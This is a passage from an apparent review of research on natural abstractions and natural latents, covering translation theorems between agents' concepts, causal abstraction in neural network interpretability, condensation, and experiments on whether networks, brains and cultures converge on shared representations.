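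Scott Garrabrant, whom Wentworth named in 2022 as working on basically the same problem, approached causality differently. *Factored Space Models* (Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues, 2024) starts from the problem that causal diagrams can't properly represent a variable alongside a deterministic summary of it. Every exact natural latent that isn't constant has this problem. In the shared-bit pair, X2 is independent of X1 given B, and also independent of B given X1, because X1 determines B. Any diagram whose arrows implied both facts would also imply that X2 is independent of X1 and B together, which is false because X2 contains B. So no causal diagram of X1, X2 and B shows exactly the independences that hold between them.

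Causal abstraction avoids this by putting the detailed and coarse variables in separate models, with a map between them. Garrabrant and colleagues want a single model that can contain both the energy of each gas particle and the temperature of the gas. They start with independent sources of randomness, called factors, and treat every variable as a function of them. The **history** of a variable is the smallest set of factors that determines it. Two variables are structurally independent if their histories share no factors, and one variable comes before another if its history is a proper subset of the other's.

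If the factors for the shared-bit pair are B, N1 and N2, the history of X1 is {B, N1}, the history of X2 is {B, N2}, and the history of the natural latent is {B}. The latent's history is the intersection of the observables' histories, so the latent comes before both of them.

Conditioning on a third variable can add factors to a variable's history. For example, once you learn that two coins landed the same way up, each coin tells you about the other, so the history of each now includes both. Using these conditional histories, Garrabrant and colleagues prove that two variables are structurally independent given a third if and only if they are statistically independent given it for every choice of probabilities for the factors. Independence that holds only for particular probabilities is therefore not structural. With two fair coins, for instance, the first coin is independent of whether the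 coins match, but not if the second coin is biased. The theorem also generalizes a standard result about causal diagrams to variables that are functions of one another.

Factored spaces suit natural latents better than diagrams do, but Garrabrant and colleagues build their framework from histories, independence and time, and do not define interventions in it. In both the common-cause model and the copying model, X1 is a function of B and N1, and X2 is a function of B and N2, so the histories are identical. Only an account of what happens when someone overwrites X1 would distinguish the models.

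### Interpreting neural networks

Causal abstraction has become an influential way to explain what neural networks compute. The 2024 survey *Causal Abstraction in Model Interpretability* traces the theory back to Rubenstein and colleagues' exact transformations. Atticus Geiger and colleagues applied the theory to neural networks in 2021, treating the network as the detailed model and a simple algorithm as the coarse one.

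Suppose a network adds three numbers, and someone thinks that a group of neurons holds the sum of the first two. They run the network on 4, 5, 6 and record the group's activity. Then they run it on 1, 2, 3, but replace the group's activity with the recorded activity. If they are right, the network should answer 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. Researchers repeat this swap with many pairs of inputs and count how often the network gives the predicted answer. Frequent matches are stronger evidence than finding that the sum can be calculated from the neurons' activity, because a network may carry information that it never uses.

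An algorithm's variables rarely have their own neurons in a network, so researchers also search for a map between the network's activity and those variables. They usually use only linear maps, although the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder et al., 2025) proves that without this restriction, and under reasonable assumptions, any network can be mapped to any algorithm.

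If different inputs still produce different activity in a layer, that activity encodes the whole input. A sufficiently powerful map can work out the algorithm's variable from the activity, change it, and translate the result back into activity. The computation then happens in the map rather than in the network. Sutter and colleagues also showed this in practice. Their maps perfectly matched language models with random weights to an algorithm for a task the models could not perform.

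They call the result a dilemma because the linear restriction may also be wrong, and without it there is no principled way to weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained large language model representing a causal variable non-linearly. But small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do use clearly non-linear representations. Linearity is therefore a reasonable working assumption for large language models, though the only evidence is that nobody has found an exception yet. The same paper ties the choice of maps to the question of which interventions on a network should count as evidence, which Rubenstein and colleagues' lists of allowed interventions already raised.

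Natural latents also allow arbitrary maps, because relabelling the values of an observable changes none of the entropies. They don't become trivial in the same way, since two observables must give the same value for the latent. In the noisy-copy pair, no map, however complicated, extracts a common value from both bits. But if the observables are two layers of a network and each retains the whole input, the whole input is an exact natural latent, whatever the network has learned to do with it. Finding something more like a concept would require observables that each retain only part of the input, such as small separate groups of neurons. The result would then depend on how one chose the groups, much as the result in causal abstraction depends on which maps one allows.

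## Theorems about whether two agents share concepts

Causal abstraction compares two models that a researcher has supplied. The convergence half of the natural abstraction hypothesis concerns models that nobody built to match, such as those of two people, or of a person and a machine. Two such models can make all the same predictions and still have different contents. In the noisy-copy pair, one agent can treat X1 as the real bit and X2 as a faulty copy, while another treats X2 as the real bit and X1 as the copy. They assign the same probability to every possible observation, but they disagree one time in ten about the real bit's value.

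### The translation theorem

Wentworth and Lorell ask when one agent can be certain that another has her concept, whatever the other agent's model looks like. Alice and Bob each have a probability model of the observables X1 and X2, and each explains them with a latent, Λ_A for Alice and Λ_B for Bob. The theorem rests on two assumptions:

- **Agreement on observables.** Both models give the same distribution P(X1,X2).
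- **Mediation.** Each agent's latent mediates between X1 and X2 in that agent's own model.

Otherwise Bob's latent can be anything. The two agents may disagree about the rest of the world, and neither agent's model has to be true. Under these assumptions, Λ_A is a function of each latent Λ_B that Bob could have if and only if Λ_A is a natural latent.

The "if" direction follows from the theorem that a mediator determines every redundant latent. Bob's latent Λ_B is a mediator. If Λ_A is natural, it is redundant, so Λ_B determines it.

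For the "only if" direction, suppose that Λ_A is a function of every latent Bob could have. X1 is itself a mediator, so Bob could use it as his latent, which means Λ_A must be a function of X1. By the same argument, Λ_A must be a function of X2. Λ_A therefore satisfies redundancy, and it mediates by assumption, so it is a natural latent.

This second proof is short because Bob has so much freedom in choosing his latents. Alice has to allow for a Bob whose "concept" is a record of every molecule in one chunk of gas, which no real mind would use. If Bob could use only latents that a mind could hold, natural latents would still translate, but other latents might too. Wentworth and Lorell therefore claim that their conditions are the most general only when there are no further constraints.

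The guarantee also covers translation in only one direction. In the shared-bit pair, Alice can use B as her latent and Bob can use all of X1. Bob's latent then determines Alice's, but Alice's has nothing corresponding to the private bit in Bob's. The agents can translate both ways only if both latents are natural.

Neither proof uses Alice's mediation condition. Any redundant latent of hers translates, including a constant or the majority result in the batches of coin flips. The condition matters because it requires her concept to account for everything that X1 and X2 share, so she cannot meet the guarantee with a concept that carries no information.

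### Errors and disagreements

When the conditions hold only approximately, the inequality behind the mediator theorem still implies that the uncertainty about Alice's latent given Bob's is at most Bob's mediation error plus Alice's two redundancy errors. Conversely, if Alice can guarantee an uncertainty of at most δ bits against every exact mediator, then each of her redundancy errors is at most δ, because Bob could choose X1 or X2, which are both exact mediators. Her redundancy errors therefore determine the best guarantee she can make against exact mediators to within a factor of two.

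Neither model contains both latents, so neither specifies how Λ_A and Λ_B vary together. The inequality does not require this information because it holds for every joint distribution consistent with the two models.

In the noisy-copy pair, suppose both agents use the hidden bit that X1 and X2 noisily copy. The theorem then allows 0.60 bits of uncertainty about a one-bit latent. If each agent independently guesses the hidden bit from the observables, using the same probabilities, their guesses differ about 5.6% of the time, which leaves 0.31 bits of uncertainty about one guess given the other. So even two agents with identical models need not have exactly the same concept when the natural latent is poor.

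Wentworth and Lorell include no error term for disagreement between the agents' predictions, and large disagreements break the theorem. If Bob believes that the two variables of the shared-bit pair are independent, a constant mediates between them in his model, and B is not a function of a constant. Small disagreements can be harmless. If Bob thinks that the shared bits differ once in a million cases, then in his model X2 leaves only 0.00002 bits of uncertainty about the shared bit in X1, and the inequality, applied inside his model, limits the translation error to the same amount.

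### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem applies wherever a natural latent exists, but it doesn't show that ordinary concepts such as "tree" or "promise" are natural latents over any pair of observables. Wentworth and Lorell give simpler examples, most of them as intuition. The most general is a random process with separate timescales. Over an hour, the heat in a sealed thermos of coffee hardly changes, while the motion of the molecules becomes thoroughly scrambled. The heat content should therefore be approximately a natural latent between the flask now and the flask in an hour. Unlike the telephone theorem, this example needs no infinite limit. The heat content won't be a natural latent between the flask now and the flask next week, because the coffee will have cooled to room temperature by then.

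Wentworth and Lorell also apply the theorem to scientific change. Suppose an old theory correctly predicts two parts of the world, and a new theory introduces latents that explain every interaction between them. If the old theory's concept is a natural latent over those two parts, it must be a function of the new theory's latents. A scientist could in principle check whether the concept is a natural latent before the new theory exists. This use of the result is attractive because it assumes nothing about the new theory except that it explains the interactions. However, the check depends on the accuracy of the old theory's predictions, and the scientist must first choose the two parts.

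The theorem also does not show that agents learn natural latents, or help them work out which latent each of the other's words refers to. Wentworth and Lorell say that matching words to latents is hard work that remains to be done.

They give an informal argument about learning. A natural latent is the smallest mediator, so a system that predicts some observables from others through a limited-bandwidth channel should often pass the natural latent through that channel. A natural latent is also the largest redundant latent, so a system whose reasoning must still work when individual inputs fail should often track it. They present this as intuition and say that it was not the main focus of their paper.

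The bandwidth argument works well when the channel is wide enough to carry the natural latent. In the shared-bit pair, a system that must predict X2 from X1 and can send only one bit should send B. But for the two computers that hold the same million-bit file, a ten-bit channel is too narrow, and the argument gives no reason to send any particular ten bits.

The robustness argument supports something weaker than redundancy. Suppose one sensor reports a fair bit, another reports a second, independent bit, and a third reports whether the two differ. Any two sensors determine both bits, so a system can still track both bits after losing any one sensor. But no single sensor determines both bits, so they are not a redundant latent.

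### Recovering the true hidden variables

Statisticians instead assume that hidden variables of a certain kind generated the data, and prove that everyone who fits the data with a model of that kind must recover those same variables, up to harmless changes such as reordering or rescaling. A model with this property is **identifiable**.

Without extra assumptions, identifiability often fails. If two hidden variables are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, rotating them gives another pair with the same distribution. A flexible enough model can undo the rotation when it generates the data, so it is impossible to tell from any amount of data which pair was the real one. Researchers in causal representation learning, who look for hidden variables that cause one another, often avoid this problem by using data from several environments or under several interventions.

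*Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* (2025) uses classes of examples instead. Some hidden concepts depend on an example's class and others do not, and a table records which classes affect which concepts. In photographs of animals, for example, stripes depend on the species but lighting does not. The concepts are independent given the class. Classes differ in which concepts belong to them, and these differences provide the contrast that a single undivided data set lacks.

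*Concept Component Analysis* (2026) has a theorem of this type for language models. A model turns the preceding text x into a list of m numbers, f(x), and combines it with a list g(y) for each possible next word-piece y to predict which one comes next. The theorem assumes that hidden concepts z lie behind both the text and what follows it, and it has two further conditions:

- There are m + 1 word-pieces for which the differences between g(y) and the g of one of them form an invertible m × m matrix. In effect, the possible continuations are varied enough to probe every direction in the model's internal space.
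- H(z|x) is close to zero, so the preceding text almost determines the concepts.

Then f(x) is approximately a linear mixture of the log probabilities of each value of each concept given the text, plus a constant.

The second condition is the redundancy condition for one observable, the preceding text. The theorem doesn't require the next word-piece to determine the concepts on its own, which would be unrealistic. Its conclusion is stronger than Wentworth and Lorell's in one respect, because a linear mixture is a simple form that a researcher can look for, whereas "a function of Bob's latent" could be any function.

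The theorem concerns a single agent but has consequences for two. When two language models meet its conditions for the same hidden concepts, their representations are both mixtures of the same list. If the list has no more entries than each representation has numbers, and the mixing loses no information, each representation is a linear function of the other. But 10,000 yes/no concepts give a list of 20,000 entries, which a representation of 4,096 numbers has to compress. Two models can compress it differently, and then neither representation need determine the other.

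These stronger conclusions depend on the assumption that true concepts of the required form exist. Identifiability theorems show when learners would find such concepts, so they aren't evidence that the world contains them. Wentworth and Lorell assume less about the world, but their agents must already agree on predictions.

### Competent agents have to model the world

That premise of agreement has some support from a different set of theorems. Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt's *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) considers an agent that observes some variables and makes a decision, which doesn't affect the other variables its payoff depends on. The agent has to keep doing well under a large range of interventions on those variables. Richens and Everitt prove that, apart from coincidental exceptions, the agent's optimal decisions alone are enough to work out the causal diagram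 and the probabilities of the variables that affect the payoff. If the agent is only nearly optimal, its decisions are enough to work out an approximate causal model.

The two causal models of the shared-bit pair show how an agent's decisions can reveal its model. Suppose someone sets X1 to (1,0) and offers the agent a choice between a guaranteed 60 cents and a bet that pays a dollar if the first bit of X2 is 1. If X2 copies the bit from X1, the bet is certain to win and the agent should take it. If both copy an outside bit, setting X1 doesn't affect X2, so the bet has a 50% chance of winning and the agent should take the 60 cents. An agent that chooses well in both environments is acting on the difference between the causal models.

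*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Everitt and two colleagues, 2025) concerns agents that pursue goals over many steps in an environment whose state they can see completely. Suppose a robot's push opens a sticking door 30% of the time, and we let the robot choose between the goal that the door opens at most k times in 100 pushes and the goal that it opens more than k times. As k rises, a competent robot will switch from the second goal to the first at about 30, which reveals the probability. We can estimate the probabilities of all the environment's transitions by offering enough such choices. The estimates improve as the agent becomes more competent and can handle longer goals. An agent that pursues only immediate goals need not contain this information.

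Each theorem is about a single agent, but two agents whose models are close to the truth also have models close to each other. They would therefore approximately meet Wentworth and Lorell's first condition, though not necessarily the second. Both theorems take the variables as given, so they concern what an agent must know about those variables, not which hidden concepts it uses to organize that knowledge. Also, "contains a model" here means that an outsider can extract the model from the agent's behaviour, which doesn't imply that any part of the agent represents it in a readable form.

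In the 2024 theorem, the recovered model covers only variables that affect the agent's payoff. A farmer and an astronomer could both be perfectly robust at their own tasks, yet their recovered models could have almost no variables in common.

### Condensation

Among recent work on concepts, Sam Eisenstat's theory of **condensation** is the most similar to natural latents. *Condensation*, a review of his 2025 paper, notes that the two theories have similar goals and methods, since both aim to explain how an agent should choose its latent variables.

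Ordinary information theory studies how to encode information when the reader will want all of it. Condensation studies how to encode it so that a reader can answer a particular question without reading everything. *Condensation and relevance* describes compression as mashing all the information together and condensation as sorting it into separate droplets. A compressed telephone directory takes up little space, but finding one number may require unpacking all of it.

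Suppose information is stored in notebooks, each labelled with the questions it helps to answer. With two observables there are three notebooks, one for questions about X1 only, one for X2 only, and a common one for both. For the shared-bit pair, the best arrangement puts B in the common notebook and each private bit in the notebook for its own observable. Someone who wants one observable reads its notebook and the common one, 2 bits in total, and someone who wants both observables reads all 3 bits. These totals equal the entropy of the single observable and the joint entropy of the pair, so no one reads more than necessary.

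The waste in other cases turns out to be familiar. Let the common notebook hold a latent Λ, and let each of the others record only what Λ leaves open about its observable. Reading about X1 then costs

H(Λ) + H(X1|Λ) = H(X1) + H(Λ|X1)

bits, so the excess is Λ's redundancy error. Reading about both observables costs

H(Λ) + H(X1|Λ) + H(X2|Λ) = H(X1,X2) + I(X1;X2|Λ) + H(Λ|X1,X2),

so the excess is the mediation error plus any noise in Λ. For two observables, a filing system without waste therefore exists exactly when an exact natural latent does. In the noisy-copy pair, an empty common notebook wastes 0.53 bits for anyone who wants both variables, and a common notebook that holds X1 wastes 0.47 bits for anyone who wants X2.

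It follows that if two people file the same pair of observables without waste, both common notebooks hold the natural latent, so each determines the other. If every excess is small, each common notebook nearly determines the other, as approximate natural latents do. *Research directions in condensation varieties of objectivity* highlights an objectivity theorem in Eisenstat's paper, a similar result for larger families of variables. Like the translation theorem, it compares two agents' latents, but it requires both agents to organize their information well, whereas Wentworth and Lorell let Bob use any mediator, however wasteful.

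Condensation also handles a case that natural latents don't. Suppose we add a third observable X3, unrelated to the shared-bit pair. No latent is natural over all three, because B can't be recovered from X3, and a latent without B leaves X1 and X2 dependent. B is a natural latent only if one chooses to look at X1 and X2 on their own. Condensation has a notebook for every group of questions, so B goes in the notebook for X1 and X2, and the notebook for all three stays empty.

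### Ranking summaries by usefulness

The forum essay *Natural Abstraction* examines when agents with different goals will prefer the same compression of their environment's state. In its model, an agent sees that state, compresses it into one of n signals, and chooses an action knowing only the signal.

David Blackwell's theorem from the 1950s shows that one way of compressing states is at least as good as another for every goal exactly when you can produce the second's signals by merging or scrambling the first's. So if two different ways of sorting states into n groups leave no group empty, each is better than the other for some goals. For example, with only two signals for four kinds of weather, a skier and a farmer may well want to group the weather differently.

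Agents agree more when their goals depend on the environment in a common way. Suppose each agent's payoff depends only on its actions and on some system S that the environment gives information about. The smallest compression of the environment that allows the best decisions for every such goal then groups together environment states that give the same probabilities for S. This is the minimal sufficient statistic again, derived here from decision-making.

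The essay also shows that agents with different capacities can converge on unrelated concepts. In one example, an environment has two independent features, one with four possible values and one with five. An agent can get any outcome it wants by matching its action to either feature, but actions matched to the first feature fail 1% of the time. An agent with four signals should encode the first feature and succeed 99% of the time. If it encoded the second, it would confuse two of the five values and succeed only 80% of the time. An agent with five signals should encode the second feature and always succeed. Agents with the same number of signals therefore encode the same feature, whatever outcomes they want, but the two groups' concepts share no information.

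In another example, agents with four signals all agree. Agents with five to thirteen signals disagree, because each uses the extra signals for the outcome it wants most. Agents with fourteen signals agree again.

These results apply across agents, and they are more worrying for the hypothesis than the translation theorem suggests. The gap in capacity between a person and a much more capable machine is larger than the gap between four signals and five. The essay reports a partial answer from Wentworth. People can reason about the fact that oak trees share a DNA sequence without holding the sequence in their heads, so a concept can be useful to a mind too small to contain it. The essay leaves open whether some concepts are so complex that a smaller mind couldn't refer to them.

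The examples are also artificial. The environment is a set of states with no parts or distances, so nothing in it corresponds to mediation or redundancy. The agents always choose the best possible actions. The essay's weaker positive result is that agents in the same environment will almost always share some preferences between abstractions, though how many they share depends on the environment.

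### Does the choice of variables decide the answer?

Wentworth and Lorell assume that Alice and Bob divide the world into the same observables. Lang, Chan and Jenner used two particles and a change of coordinates to show how much depends on this assumption. In a numerical version of their example, suppose both particles are about 10 metres to your left or both about 10 metres to your right, each with an independent, normally distributed scatter of 1 metre. Either particle's position reveals the side, so the side is very nearly an exact natural latent, and it carries 1 bit of information. If we instead describe the same particles by their midpoint and the displacement from one to the other, these two variables are independent, and only the midpoint carries information about the side. The natural latent is then a constant, although the particles have not changed.

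Wentworth again answered that physics is local. He added that an agent's senses don't normally mix distant patches of space, and that how one describes each patch internally doesn't matter.

Jenner remained doubtful that every reasonable change of variables splits into local ones. Besides the centre-of-mass example, he pointed out that many local changes applied in succession, each overlapping the last, can together mix variables from across the system.

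The physicist who compared Wentworth's work with quantum Darwinism had met the same difficulty and settled on the same answer. In his approach, the branches of a quantum state may depend on how one divides space into regions, but they should not depend on how one describes each region. Locality looks like a good answer for two agents who move around in the same physical world. It helps less with a machine that learns from text, where the nearest thing to distance is position in a document, which needn't match any way a person would divide up the world.

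### Observers with different senses and goals

Alfred Harwood, who helped find the flaw in Wentworth and Lorell's first proof about stochastic latents, argues that when minds share concepts, it is almost entirely because the minds are alike. If two systems are identical except that one has a colour camera and the other a black-and-white one, only the first will form the concept "blue". A defender of natural abstractions could reply that systems need similar senses to share concepts. Harwood then considers systems with the same senses but different goals.

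Harwood's example is a 6 × 6 board of black and white pixels, which an agent can flip one at a time. Agent A scores points for black pixels in the top half and white ones in the bottom half. Agent B scores points for white pixels around the edge and black ones in the central 4 × 4 square. With unlimited memory, either could store a separate rule for each of the 36 pixels. If both need short programs, A will use the concepts "top half" and "bottom half", and B will use "edge" and "centre". He thinks that once the natural abstraction hypothesis requires agents to have similar senses, surroundings, constraints and goals, it comes close to the trivial claim that identical systems have identical concepts.

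Some readers replied that if both agents play on the same board, each needs the other's concepts to predict what it will do. Another reply was that quite different senses can lead to the same concept, since deafblind people have learned to understand speech by resting a hand on the speaker's face. This fits the theory well, because speech is redundant, with the same information in the movements of the face as in the sound. Another reader, defending the hypothesis, said that an agent could manage without natural abstractions, but only with exponentially more computation or data.

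The pixel game is also a weaker counterexample than it appears. If the starting pixels are independent coin tosses, no two parts of the board share any information, and the only natural latent is a constant. The theory therefore doesn't predict which concepts the agents will use, and they get their concepts from their goals instead. The example does refute the stronger claim that all useful concepts are natural abstractions.

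Wentworth conceded in a published conversation that natural abstractions depend on what an agent can observe, but he thought that goals matter much less. Suppose someone cares only about where one particular gas molecule will be later. Because the gas is chaotic, they can do no better than to use the gas's pressure, temperature and volume, unless they can measure the molecules with extreme precision. If they care about the tenth digit of the molecule's position, nothing they can observe will help, so they have no use for any abstraction.

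He also argued that some goals reward general ability. In a game where players find out the winning condition only near the end, a good player gathers resources and information that would help with many possible conditions, and so learns many abstractions. On this view, people and advanced machines could learn each other's concepts when they need them, whatever their goals. The argument makes it plausible, but does not prove, that any sufficiently general mind can learn any abstraction in the pool (claim 1c).

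### Computation and learning

Information theory ignores how long a calculation takes. Lang, Chan and Jenner illustrated this with a one-way permutation, a one-to-one scrambling of data that is easy to compute but infeasible to undo. Suppose X1 and X2 are both copies of the same long random string. Alice's latent is the string, and Bob's is the scrambled string. Both are exact natural latents and each determines the other, so the translation theorem holds with zero error. But turning Bob's concept into Alice's could take longer than the age of the universe. Wentworth agreed entirely and said his main work for the previous month had been on how agents encode abstractions.

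Redundancy provides a way around the problem in some cases. Alice's latent is a function of X1 alone, so if that function is easy to compute, Bob can calculate her latent directly from X1 without using his own concept. Similarly, two people can check that they mean the same thing by "temperature" by using thermometers in the same room. This method doesn't help someone who wants to read a concept out of a machine's internal activity, which is one of the main uses alignment researchers have in mind.

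Another commenter on the 2023 review thought the research programme needed more contact with learning theory, which studies how much data and computation a learner needs. This seems to be the most important gap, because the translation theorem assumes that the agents' predictions already match, and reaching that point may be the hard part.

An example from cryptography shows how hard it can be to find a natural latent. Let X1 be 10,000 random bits. Someone secretly chooses half of the positions, and X2 records the parity of the bits there (whether the number of 1s is odd or even), with a 1% chance of error. The true parity is a very good natural latent. X1 and X2 are exactly independent given it, X1 determines it, and X2 leaves only 0.08 bits of uncertainty about it. But nobody knows a feasible way to find the secret positions from examples, and cryptographers have designed codes on the assumption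 that none exists. Two learners with ordinary computers would both conclude that X1 and X2 are unrelated. Their predictions would agree, and a constant would be a natural latent in both models, but neither learner would have the concept that explains the data.

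## Experiments on whether networks and people share concepts

Theorems about translation do not establish whether real learners end up with matching concepts. In most experiments on this question, researchers give two neural networks the same inputs and compare their **representations**, the lists of numbers each network computes from each input.

### The platonic representation hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, proposed that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when they are trained with different data, objectives or kinds of input. The name comes from Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of real things, which correspond here to images and text.

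A vision model and a language model can't process the same input, so Huh and colleagues used 1,024 Wikipedia images paired with their captions. For each pair, they listed the ten other pairs whose images the vision model placed closest, and the ten whose captions the language model placed closest. Their score, the neighbour overlap, is the average fraction of pairs that the two lists share. It is 1 if the lists are always the same and about 0.01 if they are unrelated.

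The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours matched those of the vision models. The score reached only 0.16, or fewer than two matching neighbours in ten, and Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining mismatch is noise or a real difference. They also compared 78 vision models with one another. The models that did well on many tasks resembled each other closely, while the weaker ones varied more.

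They suggest that a network has fewer representations to choose from when it must perform many tasks, that larger networks are more likely to find the best one, and that training favours simple solutions. They also prove a convergence result for an idealized world in which every image or sentence is a one-to-one function of some underlying event. A learner that has to judge whether two observations a and b occurred close together in time ends up, under mild conditions, with a similarity between them equal to

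log [ P(a,b) / (P(a)·P(b)) ],

plus a constant. The average of this quantity is the mutual information. One-to-one functions preserve probabilities, so a learner that sees only images and a learner that sees only text arrive at the same similarities.

In such a world an image and its caption determine each other, so the event behind them is an exact natural latent, just as a file is for two computers that hold copies of it. Real captions leave out most of what is in the image. Huh and colleagues acknowledge this and found that more detailed captions raised the score.

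### Chance, layers and sample size

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found two reasons larger networks get higher similarity scores without being more alike. The first affects centred kernel alignment (CKA), a common measure of whether two networks represent the same pairs of inputs as similar. With a limited number of inputs, CKA is above zero even for unrelated networks, and it grows with the number of values in each representation. The second arises when researchers report the best match over all pairs of layers, because deeper networks have more pairs to try.

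To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions, repeated the whole analysis including the search for the best layers, and counted only the amount by which the real score exceeded nearly all the shuffled scores. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, the correlation between CKA and language ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They concluded that networks converge on which inputs are neighbours but not on the distances between them.

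*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) then enlarged the set of images and captions from 1,024 to 15 million. For one vision model and one language model, neighbour overlap fell from 0.135 to 0.008, or about one match for every twelve queries. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still had overlaps between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger sets. In a small set, both models may pick the only other car as a car's nearest neighbour. With millions to choose from, the vision model may pick a car in the same pose, while the language model picks the caption of a car of the same make.

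When Koepke and colleagues kept the list of neighbours at 1% of the set, the score stayed stable as the set grew. The models therefore agree on broad categories and differ within them. In a test of 55 language models, those that reasoned better than the 2024 models matched vision models less well than the earlier trend predicted.

This is a serious problem for the claim that all networks approach a single representation, but less so for natural abstractions. If a caption doesn't mention the pose of a car, the image and the caption don't share that information, and no theory of shared information would predict that the models agree about it. But missing detail can't explain the whole gap. Koepke and colleagues also wrote captions of up to 500 words, and the improvement levelled off at 100 to 250 words. At that point, a vision model and a language model matched only 51–58% as well as two vision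 models did in how they ordered all the distances.

Researchers still dispute whether networks share any large-scale structure. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) compared networks' minimum spanning trees, the shortest sets of links that connect all the inputs. The overlap between the trees rose with the models' size, even after correction for chance. The overlap weakened and the trend flattened when the linked inputs also had to be similar distances apart.

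*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) points out that a minimum spanning tree always links each input to its nearest neighbour. In their data these links made up about 88% of the links that two trees shared, so the measure mostly repeats neighbour overlap. They also found that the correction by Gröger and colleagues reversed a trend in CKA in one family of language models, from 0.68 to −0.85. When they compared fixed layers instead of the best-matching ones, the trend kept its sign. They regard large-scale convergence as an open question.

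Shi and colleagues also prove, for a simple linear network, that the data don't determine the representation. Two runs can perform equally well but stretch their representations differently, depending on their random starting weights. More data doesn't remove this difference, but a small penalty on large weights does. So some of the difference between networks may come from how people train them rather than from what the networks learn.

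Another difficulty is deciding which differences between representations to ignore. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that nobody can assess the platonic hypothesis until its supporters specify when two representations count as the same. Almost any two networks match if any linear map is allowed and there are few test inputs, but almost none match if all distances must agree. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) adds that scores depend on the test inputs as well as the models.

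### Features and algorithms inside networks

Other researchers look for matching parts in different networks. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2024) compared five copies of a small language model that differed only in their random starting weights. Over 100 million word-pieces, only 1–5% of neurons had a counterpart in the other copies that consistently responded to the same text.

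A concept may be spread over many neurons, so in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Universal Feature Spaces Across Large Language Models* (2024), Michael Lan and colleagues compared the features that sparse autoencoders extract. They paired features from different models that were active on the same words, and found that the paired features were arranged in significantly similar ways. But in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose found that autoencoders trained on the same part of the same language model learned partly different features when they started from different random points. In one large case, only 30% of the features were shared. So when a feature appears in one model but not in another, the difference may come from the autoencoders rather than the models.

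Small networks allow a cleaner test because researchers can work out the whole algorithm. In *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), Bilal Chughtai, Lawrence Chan and Neel Nanda trained networks to combine the operations of a mathematical group. For example, a network is given two of the 120 ways to rearrange five objects and must output the result of doing one after the other. Each group has a short list of basic ways to write its operations as matrices, so that multiplying the matrices combines the operations. The networks all seemed to use matrices from this list, but which ones they learned, and in what order, varied with the random starting weights.

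This looks like a case where claims 1a and 1b hold (the pool of abstractions is small and discrete) but the networks don't share their concepts. *The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis Implications and Evidence* discusses a distinction by John Maxwell that includes the unique abstraction hypothesis, that people and machines will converge on one definitive abstraction. This case counts against that hypothesis, but it doesn't contradict the theory of natural latents. Two independent random inputs and their result are like two fair bits and a third that records whether they differ. Any two are independent but together determine the third, so there is no natural latent for the networks to find.

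Later work has disputed which algorithm the networks use more than whether they vary. Dashiell Stander and colleagues (2024), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, explained similar networks by a different use of the group's structure. Wilson Wu and colleagues (2024) found both accounts incomplete and proposed one that combines them. They used it to prove that 45% of the networks they trained on rearrangements of five objects were at least 95% accurate. For the simpler task of adding numbers on a clock face, Gavin McCracken and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that what earlier researchers took for different algorithms are versions of the same one. So whether two networks use the same algorithm depends partly on how abstractly one describes them.

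### People, brains and cultures

To compare networks with people, psychologists often ask which of three objects is the odd one out. Changde Du and colleagues (2025), in *Human-like Object Concept Representations Emerge Naturally in Multimodal Large Language Models*, collected 4.7 million such judgements from AI models, covering 1,854 objects. They summarized the judgements with 66 dimensions, many of them easy to interpret and similar to the dimensions people use. This is good evidence that the models have human-like concepts, but the models had learned from enormous amounts of human writing.

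Lukas Muttenthaler and colleagues tested vision models on the same kind of task in *Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations* (2023). A model's training data and objective strongly affected how well it matched people, while its size and architecture had almost no effect. The result for size suggests that greater ability alone does not bring networks closer to human concepts.

Researchers have also compared networks with brain recordings. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) uses the platonic hypothesis to predict that models will match brain activity better if they are larger, are trained on more tasks, or handle several kinds of input. Waehner, Tagliazucchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Platonic Brain*, tested a related idea with 14 networks trained on EEG, recordings of the brain's electrical activity from the scalp. The networks came from five families with different architectures,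 data and objectives, and the recordings were of six people watching the same three hours of a television comedy.

Nearby moments in a recording resemble each other, which inflates similarity scores, so Waehner and colleagues subtracted the score obtained after shifting one recording in time relative to the other. The better a network represented standard features of the signal, such as its power at different frequencies, the more similar it was to networks from other families. The number of parameters did not consistently predict this similarity.

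The networks that represented the signal better also had representations more similar to those of language models given descriptions of the scenes, but only when similarity was measured by CKA. Neighbour overlap showed no consistent relationship. This is the opposite of the pattern that Gröger and colleagues found for images and text, but with six people and one data set, it is weak evidence either way. The comparison with language models is more relevant to natural abstractions, and there the neighbour overlap was only modestly higher than in the time-shifted control.

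People from different cultures share a brain architecture but differ in language and surroundings, so comparing them tests claim 1a within one species. Colour is the best-studied case. Paul Kay and Terry Regier's *Resolving the Question of Color Naming Universals* (2003) analysed how speakers of 110 unwritten languages named 330 colour chips. The centres of the colour categories clustered across languages much more than expected by chance. Noga Zaslavsky and colleagues (2018), including Tishby, later showed that the colour vocabularies of these languages lie close to an information bottleneck curve. Languages with few colour words differ from those with many mainly in how much detail they keep. But the curve depends on a model of human colour vision, so the shared structure may come from human vision as much as from the world.

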